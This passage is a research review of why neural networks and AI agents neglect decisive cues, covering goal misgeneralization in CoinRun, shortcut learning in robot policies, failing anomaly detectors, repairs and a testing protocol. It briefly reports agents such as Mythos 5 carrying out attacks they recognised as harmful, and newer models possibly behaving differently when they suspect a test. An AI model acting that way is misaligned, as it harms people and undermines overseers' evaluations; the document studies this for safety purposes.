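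Kleinman and colleagues found that ordinary, non-linear networks often don't recover. They split small photographs into left and right halves and gave each half to a separate part of a network. At first they blurred the right half, then they trained the network on sharp images for another 180 passes through the data. If the blur had lasted long enough, the neurons near the output still responded only to the left half. Accuracy fell less dramatically, because half a photograph is often enough to recognise an object, so a test of accuracy alone could have missed most of the change.

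The researchers call this a critical learning period, by analogy with animals. A child with an uncorrected problem in one eye may never recover full use of that eye, even after treatment. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise actions from two frames of a video. When the frames came from unrelated videos early in training, the network's final accuracy fell by up to 20%, even though it later trained on matched frames.

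Competition between the inputs is a plausible cause. Networks were much less affected by early mismatches if they first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of one frame from the other, a task for which both frames are useful. Kleinman and colleagues also suggest that training parts of a model on separate modalities and joining them later could create a similar problem. Their experiments used pairs of inputs of the same kind, such as two halves of a picture, so they don't show how strong the effect would be for text and images, or for a touch sensor added to a robot that already uses cameras.

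### A coloured tag that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar tested whether they could make a robot policy ignore its instructions by making the instructions redundant. They started with OpenVLA, a policy already trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. For one version, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every image from the main camera. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square always identified the task. A control version received the same training without the squares.

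With the square in place, the image fully predicts the instruction, just as the layout does in LIBERO-Object. The version with squares still followed the instruction, which suggests that redundancy alone does not determine what a policy learns. When the colour and the instruction disagreed, it did the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was gibberish or blank, it did the task that matched the colour in 7% to 8% of episodes. The control, which had no square to follow, did the corresponding task in 3% to 6%. Removing the square or changing its colour never altered the results by more than 5 percentage points.

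Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the policy could already use language, so following the instruction quickly reduced the training error and left little to gain from learning the colours. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which a fluent reader is slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green. A child who can't yet read doesn't have this difficulty. On LIBERO-Object, they suggest the policy relied on the layout because its image encoder already represented it.

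The experiment is good evidence against a purely statistical account, because making the instruction redundant left the policy's behaviour almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence for the head start. The policy might instead have failed to learn the colours because the square was only an eighth as wide as the image, or because the researchers used a form of fine-tuning that makes limited changes to a network. Training a third version with squares but no instructions would have helped to settle this. If that version had learned the colours, it would have shown that the square was learnable and that the instruction had probably got in the way.

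A head start also needs an independent measure. Otherwise, one could say after any experiment that the cue the policy learned must have had the head start. A researcher could measure how quickly training error falls with each cue alone, then use this to predict which cue a policy will follow when it trains with both.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to rewards. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally passed the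 coin and ran to the end.

Like the two rules in the table, "get the coin" and "move right" led to the same reward throughout training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, so even a few cases that separate the rules can help a lot.

Exceptions don't always have so much effect. In another game, an agent looked for cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed it at random within an area around that corner, the agent still relied on location unless the area was quite large. A likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, whereas a CoinRun agent that ran past the coin got nothing.

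An agent's goal is hard to identify from its behaviour. The CoinRun agent moved right, but its goal could have been either to keep moving right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin from the one learned by the part that chooses actions, although both learned from the same rewards.

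Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count a model as capable, roughly, if it can learn the task quickly compared with starting from scratch. The model's behaviour must fit another goal, but the definition doesn't require the model to represent or want anything.

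In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared the game with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and accumulated penalties. Its input included its past rewards, so the penalties were a decisive cue to stop following, but it continued. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They classify this as a failure of capability, because the agent no longer did anything coherent. The agent did more harm when it competently followed the wrong partner, which led to a large negative score. Doing nothing or moving randomly would usually have scored 0 or 1.

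The same thing can happen when a language model learns only from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten examples of requesting the values of two unknowns before solving a sum. When the new problem was 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it had all the values.

### Failures of capability, goal and written rules

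A model can ignore a cue without having learned the wrong goal. If a speech encoder has discarded the pitch of a voice, the rest of the model can't use it, whatever its goal, so the failure is one of capability. The robot policies that smoothly fetched the usual item instead of the requested one are closer to goal misgeneralization, especially if they could fetch the requested item in other circumstances.

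Waymo's school bus failure was different because engineers had written the rule that made the car move out of the way. The failure can be explained without a learned substitute goal, and the engineers could inspect and change the rule directly.

The language-model agents are harder to classify. In the replays, Mythos 5 could often answer that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. That rules out a simple failure to understand the cue, but it doesn't show in which training cases an unintended goal coincided with the intended one. Researchers know this exactly for CoinRun because they designed the training levels, but for large language models, outsiders usually have to infer it from behaviour.

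CoinRun doesn't fit neatly into one category. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest that a CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. In the four-place scheme, the coin would then be sensed but not represented, and no change in weighting would help. Their evidence is indirect, however. Langosco and colleagues found that agents reached the coin somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may still have influenced them.

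An agent that has no representation of the coin could still show goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, because it might learn to recognise the coin quickly. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) provides some support for this. Its agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept training on the test levels with a different algorithm and no reward information, and learned to pursue the coin.

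### Why anomaly detectors can miss the problem

An anomaly detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, so a system can stop or ask for help in unfamiliar situations. It works poorly when each cue is familiar and only the combination is new.

Suppose half of a robot's training cases pair layout A with a request for soup, and the other half pair layout B with a request for butter. If someone then swaps the requests, half the images still show layout A and half the instructions still ask for soup. The marginal distributions of images, p(v), and instructions, p(ℓ), are unchanged, but their joint distribution, p(v, ℓ), is completely different. No detector that examines only images or only instructions can do better than chance at finding the new cases, because it receives the same inputs before and after the swap.

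CoinRun is a related case within a single modality, since the agent has seen coins and the middle of levels, but never a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent could recognise this and ask for help. Whenever it asked, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins chose its next action. They tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about what to do, and Deep SVDD, a detector that learns what normal inputs look like and scores how far a new input differs from them.

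All these methods helped the agent reach the coin more often, but none did better than asking the second agent for help at random. The uncertainty measures did worse. They rarely triggered a request near the coin and mostly did so at the wall at the end of the level, after the agent had passed the coin, while random requests brought in the second agent earlier. An agent that has learned to move right has no reason to be uncertain when it sees a coin.

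Trinh and colleagues then trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first, which used the game's images, asked for help in 11.4% of the moments when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The second, which used only the agent's internal activity, asked in 6.1% of the moments with a coin and 13.4% of those without, usually near ledges. Both performed far better than the detectors, so the requests for help could have been timed much better.

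This is the main evidence that the agent didn't represent the coin, but there is another possible explanation. Coins in the test levels were often on ledges, so asking for help at ledges was a good strategy, and the second system may have learned this shortcut even if it could have detected the coin. The contrast with the first system still suggests that the coin was harder to find in the agent's internal activity than in the image. If so, a detector that relies on this activity could miss the same cue the agent missed.

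*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang et al., 2026) reports a related weakness in image classifiers. The study tested 40 detectors on images with unfamiliar additions, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Most detectors were better at spotting additions whose colour resembled the part of the image that the classifier used. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, they detected red ink more easily than black or green ink. The name refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

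Anthony and colleagues trained models to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart normally appears bright. A detector was better at finding bright squares added to the images than dark ones. To show that the classifier's task caused this difference, the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new models. The detector then became better at finding dark squares.

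The effect was larger for detectors that use a network's internal features. On the skin images, their scores fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the addition had a dissimilar colour, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based mainly on the network's output. But on colour charts that resembled the lesions, the output-based detectors scored from about 51% to 76%, where 50% is guessing, while many feature-based detectors scored above 85%. Missing the additions matters because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by about 9. Because the additions were new objects in single images, the study doesn't measure how well detectors find new combinations of familiar inputs.

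*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found a similar difference when it compared eight detectors in a simulated moon-landing game. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Delayed observations and changes in how the spacecraft responded to its controls were harder to assess, and the results needed checks for false alarms and slow detection. In these cases, a single observation may look normal even though its relation to earlier actions has changed.

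A detector that examines cues together could in principle find such cases, but most new combinations are harmless. Suppose a robot could encounter any of 1,000 scenes with any of 1,000 instructions. That makes a million possible pairs, of which 50,000 demonstrations cover at most 5%. If every pair were equally likely, a detector that flagged all unfamiliar pairs would stop the robot at least 95% of the time. A useful detector would have to distinguish harmless new pairs from those in which the familiar action is now wrong. In the soup and butter example, it would have to recognise that the instruction names a different item from the one the robot is about to fetch.

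## Whether larger models or targeted repairs fix the problem

Detecting dangerous combinations would matter less if models reliably used the relevant cues. Developers might hope that scaling up will make them do so, or they can try to repair a model's training or instructions. Scaling up can mean adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), training data or kinds of input, or moving to a newer generation of models. A new release often changes several of these at once, so comparing two models may not show which change mattered.

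### More parameters

The case for larger models is that some cues have little influence because the model reads them badly. If a larger model reads an image more accurately, the image provides stronger evidence and can outweigh misleading text, even if the model gives images and text the same relative weight as before. A larger network may also have room to learn rare exceptions as well as the usual pattern.

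Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, tested models on class diagrams, which software engineers use to plan programs. In these diagrams, an arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" can mean that a dog is a kind of animal. The researchers reversed such arrows so that they contradicted what the names suggested, then asked whether the usual relation held in the diagram. The arrows were decisive because the prompts explained the notation and told the models to disregard what they knew about the names.

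Reversing the arrow lowered the accuracy of eight open models by an average of 33 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on reversed arrows, in percent, by model size in billions of parameters.

| Model family | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B or 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 21.7 | 32.2 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 39.1 | 1.7 | 15.0 | 18.8 |

Larger models seem to avoid most of the problem in Qwen3 but do worse in InternVL3.5, though a control test changes how to interpret both results. Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials, so the models had no expectation to follow. InternVL3.5-4B was then right only 12% of the time and the 8B version 49%, with "unknown" answers counted as wrong. Since these two models couldn't read the arrows reliably even with initials, we can learn little from their scores about the influence of names. InternVL3.5-38B passed the control but still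 scored 18.8% on reversed arrows.

Qwen3-2B failed the control too, so some of the Qwen3 family's improvement came from reading diagrams better. The increase from 32% to 76% between the 4B and 8B versions is better evidence that size helped, because both passed the control.

The improvement mostly disappeared on a slightly harder test, in which the diagrams had three classes and every arrow was reversed. Qwen3-32B scored 32%, below the 2B version's 35%, and Qwen3-8B did best with 44%. Most of the larger open models scored below the 2B version in their family. A third class also makes a diagram harder to read, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

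The failure isn't inevitable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% on ordinary two-class diagrams and 91.1% on reversed ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 98.0% to 88.0%. On the three-class diagrams, GPT-5.4 scored 86.1% and Mini 65.4%. Quadrupling the area of the images left the open models' gap at about 33 points.

Other experiments measured how much weight models give each source. In Xie and Alanwar's ruler task, where a slope of 1 would match the ideal observer, the slope rose from 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. This large improvement comes from a single pair of models, and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a slope of 0.69, higher than that of Qwen3-VL-8B.

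Barua and colleagues repeated their conflict experiment with larger versions of three models. The table gives their results for real-world scenes. The last column is the product of the two ratios and shows how many times more the text contributed to the average score than the image did.

| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text contribution ÷ image contribution |
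|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.44 | 2.66 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.03 | 2.42 | 2.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.27 | 3.77 | 4.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.90 | 3.03 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.68 | 2.88 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 3.39 | 2.3 |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, the larger version gave the image relatively more weight and drew relatively stronger evidence from it. In Qwen3.5, the weights hardly changed and the text's advantage in evidence grew. All three larger models still relied heavily on the text in these scenes, though on scanned documents text and image contributed almost equally.

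Comparisons between model families show that how easily false descriptions mislead a model depends on much besides its size. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li and colleagues found that false descriptions overturned 52% of Qwen3.5-4B's right answers, 33% of Qwen3.5-9B's and 29% of Qwen3.8-27B's. LFM2.5-VL-3B, from another developer and about a ninth of the size of Qwen3.8-27B, did nearly as well as that model, with 31%. Three decision models built from Qwen3.8-27B had rates of 12%, 18% and 25%. In the best case, further training at the same size therefore lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the step from 9 to 27 billion parameters.

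Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, concluded, more pessimistically, that larger models often become better at exploiting a single input. They tested Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters, replacing either the image or the question with one from another test item. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the 34B model scored higher than the smaller ones whether both inputs were correct, the image was wrong or the question was wrong. On a set of questions about science diagrams, accuracy with the wrong image also rose with model size.

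As with the pathology questions, larger models may have learned enough to answer more questions without the image, so these results don't show that they ignore images more. The three versions also use different base language models, so size is not the only difference between them. Performance did not change with size on POPE, which tests whether a model can identify the objects in a picture and requires both the image and the question.

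The study is more persuasive as a warning about benchmarks. Only four of the 23 benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues examined consistently required both the picture and the question. On MMBench, an ensemble of the three models scored 41 points above chance even when given the wrong question, apparently by choosing the option that matched the picture. A larger model could score higher on such a test by making better use of the picture or the question alone.

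Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, provide indirect evidence from social bias. In one of their scenarios, a high-school student and an older adult give an interview, and the model is asked who is out of touch with modern times. Nothing in the scenario answers this, so the right response is "unknown". A model that picks the older adult lets an irrelevant cue decide its answer, which is not quite the same as ignoring a decisive one.

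Across 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the share of "unknown" answers was on average 29 percentage points lower when the people appeared in a picture than when the text described them. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, this gap shrank steadily from 35 points at 3B to 10 points at 72B. InternVL3.5 showed no such trend, and its 38B version had the largest gap of all, with 91% "unknown" answers for text and 38% for pictures.

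When Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models which person had the relevant attribute, all were right more than 90% of the time, so misreading the pictures doesn't explain the gap. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, was right 93% of the time but answered "unknown" to only 8% of the original questions. Part of the gap may come from the answer options, which named the people in the text version but used "left" and "right" in the picture version.

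Within some families, then, larger models use conflicting evidence better, but size is a poor guide when the model's family or training is unknown. Apart from the two GPT-5.4 models, these comparisons cover only open models, mostly with fewer than 40 billion parameters, so they can't establish how the trend continues in the strongest commercial systems. Greater ability can also make the same failure more harmful. The smallest agents in BLIND-ACT did less damage mainly because they were worse at using a computer.

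### More training data

A larger dataset may include more of the rare cases in which two cues disagree, and a few such cases can be enough, as they were in CoinRun. Adding more data in which the cues still agree does not help in this way.

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) measured this with a physical robot arm that had to put a named object in a named container. They trained the policy π0.5 on 125 to 1,000 successful demonstrations. They then tested the arm's ordinary success rate, whether an object held near its wrist camera diverted it from its target, and whether it still lifted after its gripper had closed on nothing. The table gives the results in percent.

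| Demonstrations | Task success | Went for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30 | 74 | 86 |
| 250 | 36 | 70 | 84 |
| 500 | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 66 | 80 |

Eight times as much data raised success by 18 points but lowered the two kinds of error by only 8 and 6 points. If the trend continued, halving the distractor errors from 66% would take more than six million demonstrations. The number of training steps stayed fixed, so the policy trained fewer times on each demonstration in the larger sets. Longer training might have improved the results somewhat.

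Longer training would not have added the examples missing from the data. A person steering the arm moves it towards the target, so the target usually fills the wrist camera's view and "reach for the nearest object" fits the demonstrations. The empty grasp is a more basic problem. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so the data contain no example of it doing anything else.

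Adding data from other settings may not help either. A policy that Xie and Alanwar trained on all four LIBERO suites still ignored swapped instructions in scenes where the layout had always identified the task, because the extra data did not vary the task within those layouts.

Broad training before the final round can keep a robot policy from relying on a shortcut without making it reliable in new combinations. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) compared the small policy SmolVLA with a version whose movement-producing part had no earlier robot training. Both learned to put a cube on a mat to the left or right, and in training each side always had its own background colour. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the version without earlier robot training always tried the task that matched the background. SmolVLA never did, but it completed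 the instructed task only 5% of the time.

### More kinds of input

A new sensor may supply the only evidence of a danger, and an ideal observer can't lose accuracy, on average, by adding one, because it can give an unhelpful cue almost no weight. Trained networks don't have this guarantee, as Huang and colleagues' theorem on modality competition showed.

In PerturBot, removing the wrist camera reduced distraction but also took away information the robot needed. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy without the camera, the nearby distractor diverted the arm in 12% of trials, down from 68%. But success on the main task fell from 42% to 26%, and when the nearby object was the one the robot was supposed to fetch, the policy chose it 48% of the time, down from 88%.

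Other added inputs have helped little, like the force readings given to π0.5 by the first two methods, or have done harm, like transcripts with misleading words. Even text that contains nothing that should change an answer can have an effect. In *Melange*, a neutral description of the scene that mentioned neither person improved results, raising the share of "unknown" answers to the pictures by 5 points on average and by 16 points for InternVL3.5-14B.

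### Newer generations

A newer model may have better data and training methods as well as more parameters, and its developers may have worked on failures that researchers found in earlier models. The case for progress across generations is therefore stronger than the case for size alone, but it is also harder to identify what caused any improvement.

Results for open models are mixed. Madaan and colleagues compared four fairly small models released between May 2024 and late 2025. The two Qwen models scored about ten points higher on MMBench than Cambrian-1, but they also scored much higher than it when given the wrong question. On Xie and Alanwar's ruler task, Qwen3-VL-8B adjusted less to reliability than its similarly sized predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

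In *Melange*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered "unknown" 96% of the time when the scenario was in text, more than any other model, but only 54% of the time for pictures. The older Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so 85% of the time for pictures. Rezaei and colleagues suspect the cause is the newer model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each input, because Qwen3.6-27B lacks this design and scored 80%. But the mixture-of-experts model did best within InternVL3.5, so the design alone can't be the explanation.

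Recent commercial models have overcome some simple versions of the problem. GPT-5.4 no longer lost accuracy when a single arrow contradicted the names, and every model that Gurram and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, asked for a better image when given a grey rectangle. But the same models often reported a finding after the researchers erased the lesion from a scan. Success with an obvious conflict or a missing image is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle subtler cases.

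The results for agents are mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra attempted more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons are uncertain because the newer models' suspicion that they were in a test or simulation may have affected their behaviour.

### Repairing the training data

More demonstrations of the same kind had helped little, so Liu and colleagues changed what the data contained. They pasted distractors into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path so that the recorded movement was still correct. They added detailed instructions, such as which mug the left hand should grasp and where. They also recorded random movements and failed attempts, cut them into segments and labelled each segment with what the robot had actually done, such as moving an empty gripper to the left and opening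 it.

With the same 500 demonstrations, these changes raised success from 42% to 84%. Distractor errors fell from 68% to 20%, and lifts after an empty grasp fell from 82% to 24%. The policy still chose the nearby object in 90% of trials when that was the target, and it lifted 92% of the objects it had grasped, so it had not simply learned to ignore its wrist camera or to hesitate.

The researchers also tested whether any extra variety would have worked just as well. In each row below, they replaced one of the three changes with an imitation that adds a similar amount of data or text.

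| Change on its own | Success | Imitation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors away from the gripper's path | 52% | Distractors anywhere in view | 40% |
| Detailed instructions | 54% | Paraphrased instructions | 44% |
| Random and failed movements | 56% | More successful demonstrations | 46% |

Success stayed within 4 percentage points of the original 42% with the imitations. A distractor in the gripper's path slightly lowered it, probably because the recorded movement was no longer the right response to the image. With 50 test layouts, differences of a few points could be chance, but the doubling from all three changes together is too large to dismiss as chance.

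Adding data also helped more after the repair. With 1,000 demonstrations, success reached 96%, and the two error rates fell to 14% and 18%. This supports the explanation that π0.5 could learn from the right cases, but the original demonstrations lacked them.

The gains were smaller in a simulation with 50 two-armed tasks. After training only on tidy scenes, the repaired policy succeeded 58.2% of the time in scenes with new clutter, lighting and textures, compared with 46.0% for the original. In tidy scenes, success rose from 70.7% to 73.4%.

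The repair adds nothing to the cost of running the robot, but developers first have to record failures, check the new labels and know roughly which shortcuts to break. Relabelling can't teach a skill that nobody recorded. A robot will learn to reopen its gripper and try again only if some of its training data show that.

### Repairing the training objective

Gerigk and colleagues kept the same demonstrations but changed what the network learned from them. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the policy's image features, while the part of the network that produces those features is trained to make the classifier fail. The policy can then identify the task more easily from the instruction than from the image.

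After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so the method doesn't erase the visual cue. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training, so the part of the policy that learned the movements couldn't rely on them and used the instruction instead.

To test the method, they trained policies on two tasks, each always shown from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The table gives results in percent before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

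| Policy | Completed the instructed task, angles swapped | Attempted the task that matched the angle | Success with familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in π0 with almost no loss of performance on familiar tasks. In π0.5, it worked in only two of three runs. In the third, the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success on familiar pairings fell by 21 points. These results also add to the doubts that larger models fix the problem, because SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5 but never followed the misleading angle, even before the repair.

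An experiment on a physical robot paired each task with a cup colour and a background. When these pairings were swapped, a variant of SmolVLA went from following the colour and background in every trial to following the instruction in every trial. Each result comes from a single training run, with 20 trials per combination.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried penalising the policy directly for attending to the image. This made language the main influence on π0's internal representation of its actions, but the policy still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped trials and completed the instructed task in only 3%. The amount of attention a network gives an input is a poor measure of how much that input affects the robot's behaviour.

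Scrubbing adds little computation, but someone has to label the tasks and choose how strongly to apply the method to each policy. The researchers chose that strength partly by looking at success in the swapped combinations, so a developer who doesn't know in advance which cues will stop appearing together may get worse results. They also tested only pairs of tasks, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a robot that has learned hundreds.

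In LangForce, Lian and colleagues tried to reward a policy for using the instruction. They added a score to the training objective:

score = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The score is high when the action a reveals more about the instruction ℓ than the image v does on its own. Suppose a scene is equally likely to come with "put the bowl in the drawer" or "put the bowl on the stove". From the image alone, the right instruction has a probability of 0.5. If the robot's movement makes clear which instruction it is following, the probability rises to nearly 1, and the score is about log 2. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the image already gives that instruction a probability of 1, so the score can't be above zero, and in principle this is where the method helps least.

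Lian and colleagues trained a policy this way on recordings of real robots and tested it on four tasks in simulated scenes that looked different. The policy succeeded in 66.5% of trials, compared with 55.2% for a similar policy trained without the added score. The finished policy needs no extra computation, but training must process each example both with and without the instruction.

It is less clear that the policy improved because it used the instruction more. The benchmark tests success in unfamiliar-looking scenes, and a policy could do better there by recognising objects or moving more accurately. The researchers also departed from the formula when they calculated the score. They took the action information from a branch of the network that receives only the image, so it can't reveal more about the instruction than the image does. Swapping instructions within a scene would test the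 explanation more directly.

### Repairing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest repair because it requires no training, and it can work when a model has detected a cue but isn't using it. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, an instruction to consult the image first brought a modest improvement, mainly in such cases.

General instructions are often too weak to fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues told their models that the diagram was the only valid evidence, but most of the open models still followed the names. In BLIND-ACT, many failures remained with safety prompts. Instructions can also backfire, as when Asadi and colleagues asked models to rely on the visual evidence but provided no image.

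Where an instruction appears also matters. Anthropic's reminder about which systems were in scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns. A developer could repeat the reminder before every risky action, but would first need a way to recognise those actions.

Prompts and training changes that make a model more sceptical of one input can also make it ignore correct information. Li and colleagues' decision models resisted false descriptions better than the general-purpose models did. But true descriptions raised the general-purpose models' accuracy by an average of 10.3 points and lowered the decision models' accuracy by 3.4. One decision model, TypeSafe Jev, lost 19 points with true descriptions.

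## How to test whether a system uses a decisive cue

A repair can make a system follow one cue by training it to ignore another, so a test needs cases where the system should change its action and cases where it shouldn't. The test should also show at which stage the system loses the cue, because new sensors, new training data and a rewritten rule fix different faults.

The table lists eight steps in order. The order matters because a conflict between two cues reveals little about how the system weighs them if it can't read one of them.

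| Step | Places of loss it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the cue and the right action | None by itself, but every later step depends on it | Cues that nobody thought of |
| Present the cue alone | Never sensed; sensed but not represented | Neglect that appears only when other cues are present |
| Remove each cue | Any of the four, without showing which | Neglect of a cue that another input duplicates |
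| Set cues in conflict | Outweighed or overridden, if the system can read the cue alone | Which of those two it was |
| Vary each cue's reliability | Outweighed | Rules that override a correct conclusion |
| Record the action and the system's internal conclusion | Separates outweighed from overridden | Causes that leave no trace in the logs |
| Test new pairings of familiar cues | Not represented or outweighed outside familiar combinations | Pairings left out of the test |
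| Let the system's actions change its later inputs | Cues missed because of timing; rules that act after a correct start | Failures too rare for the number of runs |

A hypothetical warehouse robot can illustrate the steps. It uses a camera and lidar to drive along aisles, and a grey shutter sometimes closes an aisle.

### Name the cue and test it alone

The decisive cue is a lidar reading of a solid surface across the aisle. If there is a surface, the robot should stop at least a metre short and wait until the shutter opens. If there is none, it should drive on. The test must include open aisles because otherwise a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

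Benchmarks for vision-language models can use the same kind of pairing. Madaan and colleagues say that the simplest way to make both the picture and the question necessary is to ensure that changing either one changes the answer. Two of the benchmarks they examined ask two questions about the same picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so a model that uses only the picture must get one wrong.

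The tester then gives the robot's software the lidar data without the camera image. Suppose the software reports "blocked" in 190 of 200 scenes with a closed shutter and in 4 of 200 with an open aisle. For the 10 closed shutters it missed, the tester can check the raw recording to see whether the lidar failed to detect the shutter or the software misread the data.

If a model answers in text, the tester can ask about the cue in a separate question. Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to describe each input and also looked for traces of the input inside the network. They distinguish information that never enters the model's internal activity from information that enters but doesn't reach the answer, and either failure could produce a poor description.

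### Remove each cue

The ablation gap is the system's accuracy with its normal inputs minus its accuracy after the tester removes one cue. Madaan and colleagues recommend replacing the input with one from another test case rather than blanking it out. A model may respond unpredictably to a blank because it is unlike anything in training, whereas the replacement is an ordinary input that doesn't match the case. They measure accuracy with both inputs intact, with each one replaced, and with both replaced. The last measurement gives a baseline for guessing. They also recommend repeating the analysis for each type of question, because a dataset that looks balanced overall can include groups of questions that a model can answer from one input alone.

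The tester runs the robot on 400 scenes per condition, half of them with the shutter closed.

| Inputs | Right actions out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same scene | 360 | 90% |
| Lidar data from another scene | 300 | 75% |
| Camera image from another scene | 250 | 62.5% |
| Both from other scenes | 200 | 50% |

The ablation gap is 15 percentage points for the lidar and 27.5 for the camera. If each condition uses different scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the lidar's gap is:

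0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/400 + 0.75 × 0.25/400) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.05

The interval runs from about 10 to 20 points, so the lidar affects what the robot does. The gap understates that effect, because a reading from another scene still matches the true state of the aisle about half the time. But the gap doesn't show whether the robot would follow the lidar if it conflicted with the camera.

### Set the cues in conflict

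The tester now covers the closed shutter with a life-size photograph of an open aisle and runs 200 trials. The robot stops correctly in 70, drives on in 110 and does something else in 20, such as stopping too late. The conflict-following rate for the lidar is the share of trials in which the robot does what the lidar supports, 70/200 = 35%. Its 95% confidence interval is:

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/200) ≈ 0.35 ± 0.07

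The rate is therefore between about 28% and 42%. The tester should also run the opposite conflict, in which the camera image suggests a shutter and the lidar detects open space. Otherwise, a robot that stopped whenever its sensors disagreed would seem to follow the lidar perfectly.

The next measure is the share of failures among cases where the system read the cue correctly. To identify those cases, the tester gives the software the lidar data from the same 200 trials without the camera images.

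| Conclusion from the lidar alone | Stopped correctly | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 68 | 122 | 190 |
| Open | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The robot failed in 122 of the 190 cases where it could read the cue (64%, interval about 57% to 71%). It took the wrong action in only 10% of ordinary scenes, so its ordinary error rate can't explain most of these failures.

Dividing by the number of failures instead gives 122/130 = 94%. This figure is more useful for choosing a repair, because it shows that a perfect lidar reader could have prevented at most the other 8 failures. Li and colleagues' tests of decision models in *MM-SystemOneBias* allow a similar calculation. When false claims accompanied a task, roughly 70% of the models' errors involved claims they had rejected when asked about them separately.

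The tester can use the robot's logs to tell the two remaining explanations apart. Suppose the software's combined map showed the aisle as open in 110 of the 122 failures and as blocked in the other 12. Then the camera outweighed the lidar in 110 failures, and in the other 12 a driving rule overrode the correct conclusion that the aisle was blocked. Many neural networks have no such map to inspect, so the tester would have to use probes or change the network's internal activity.

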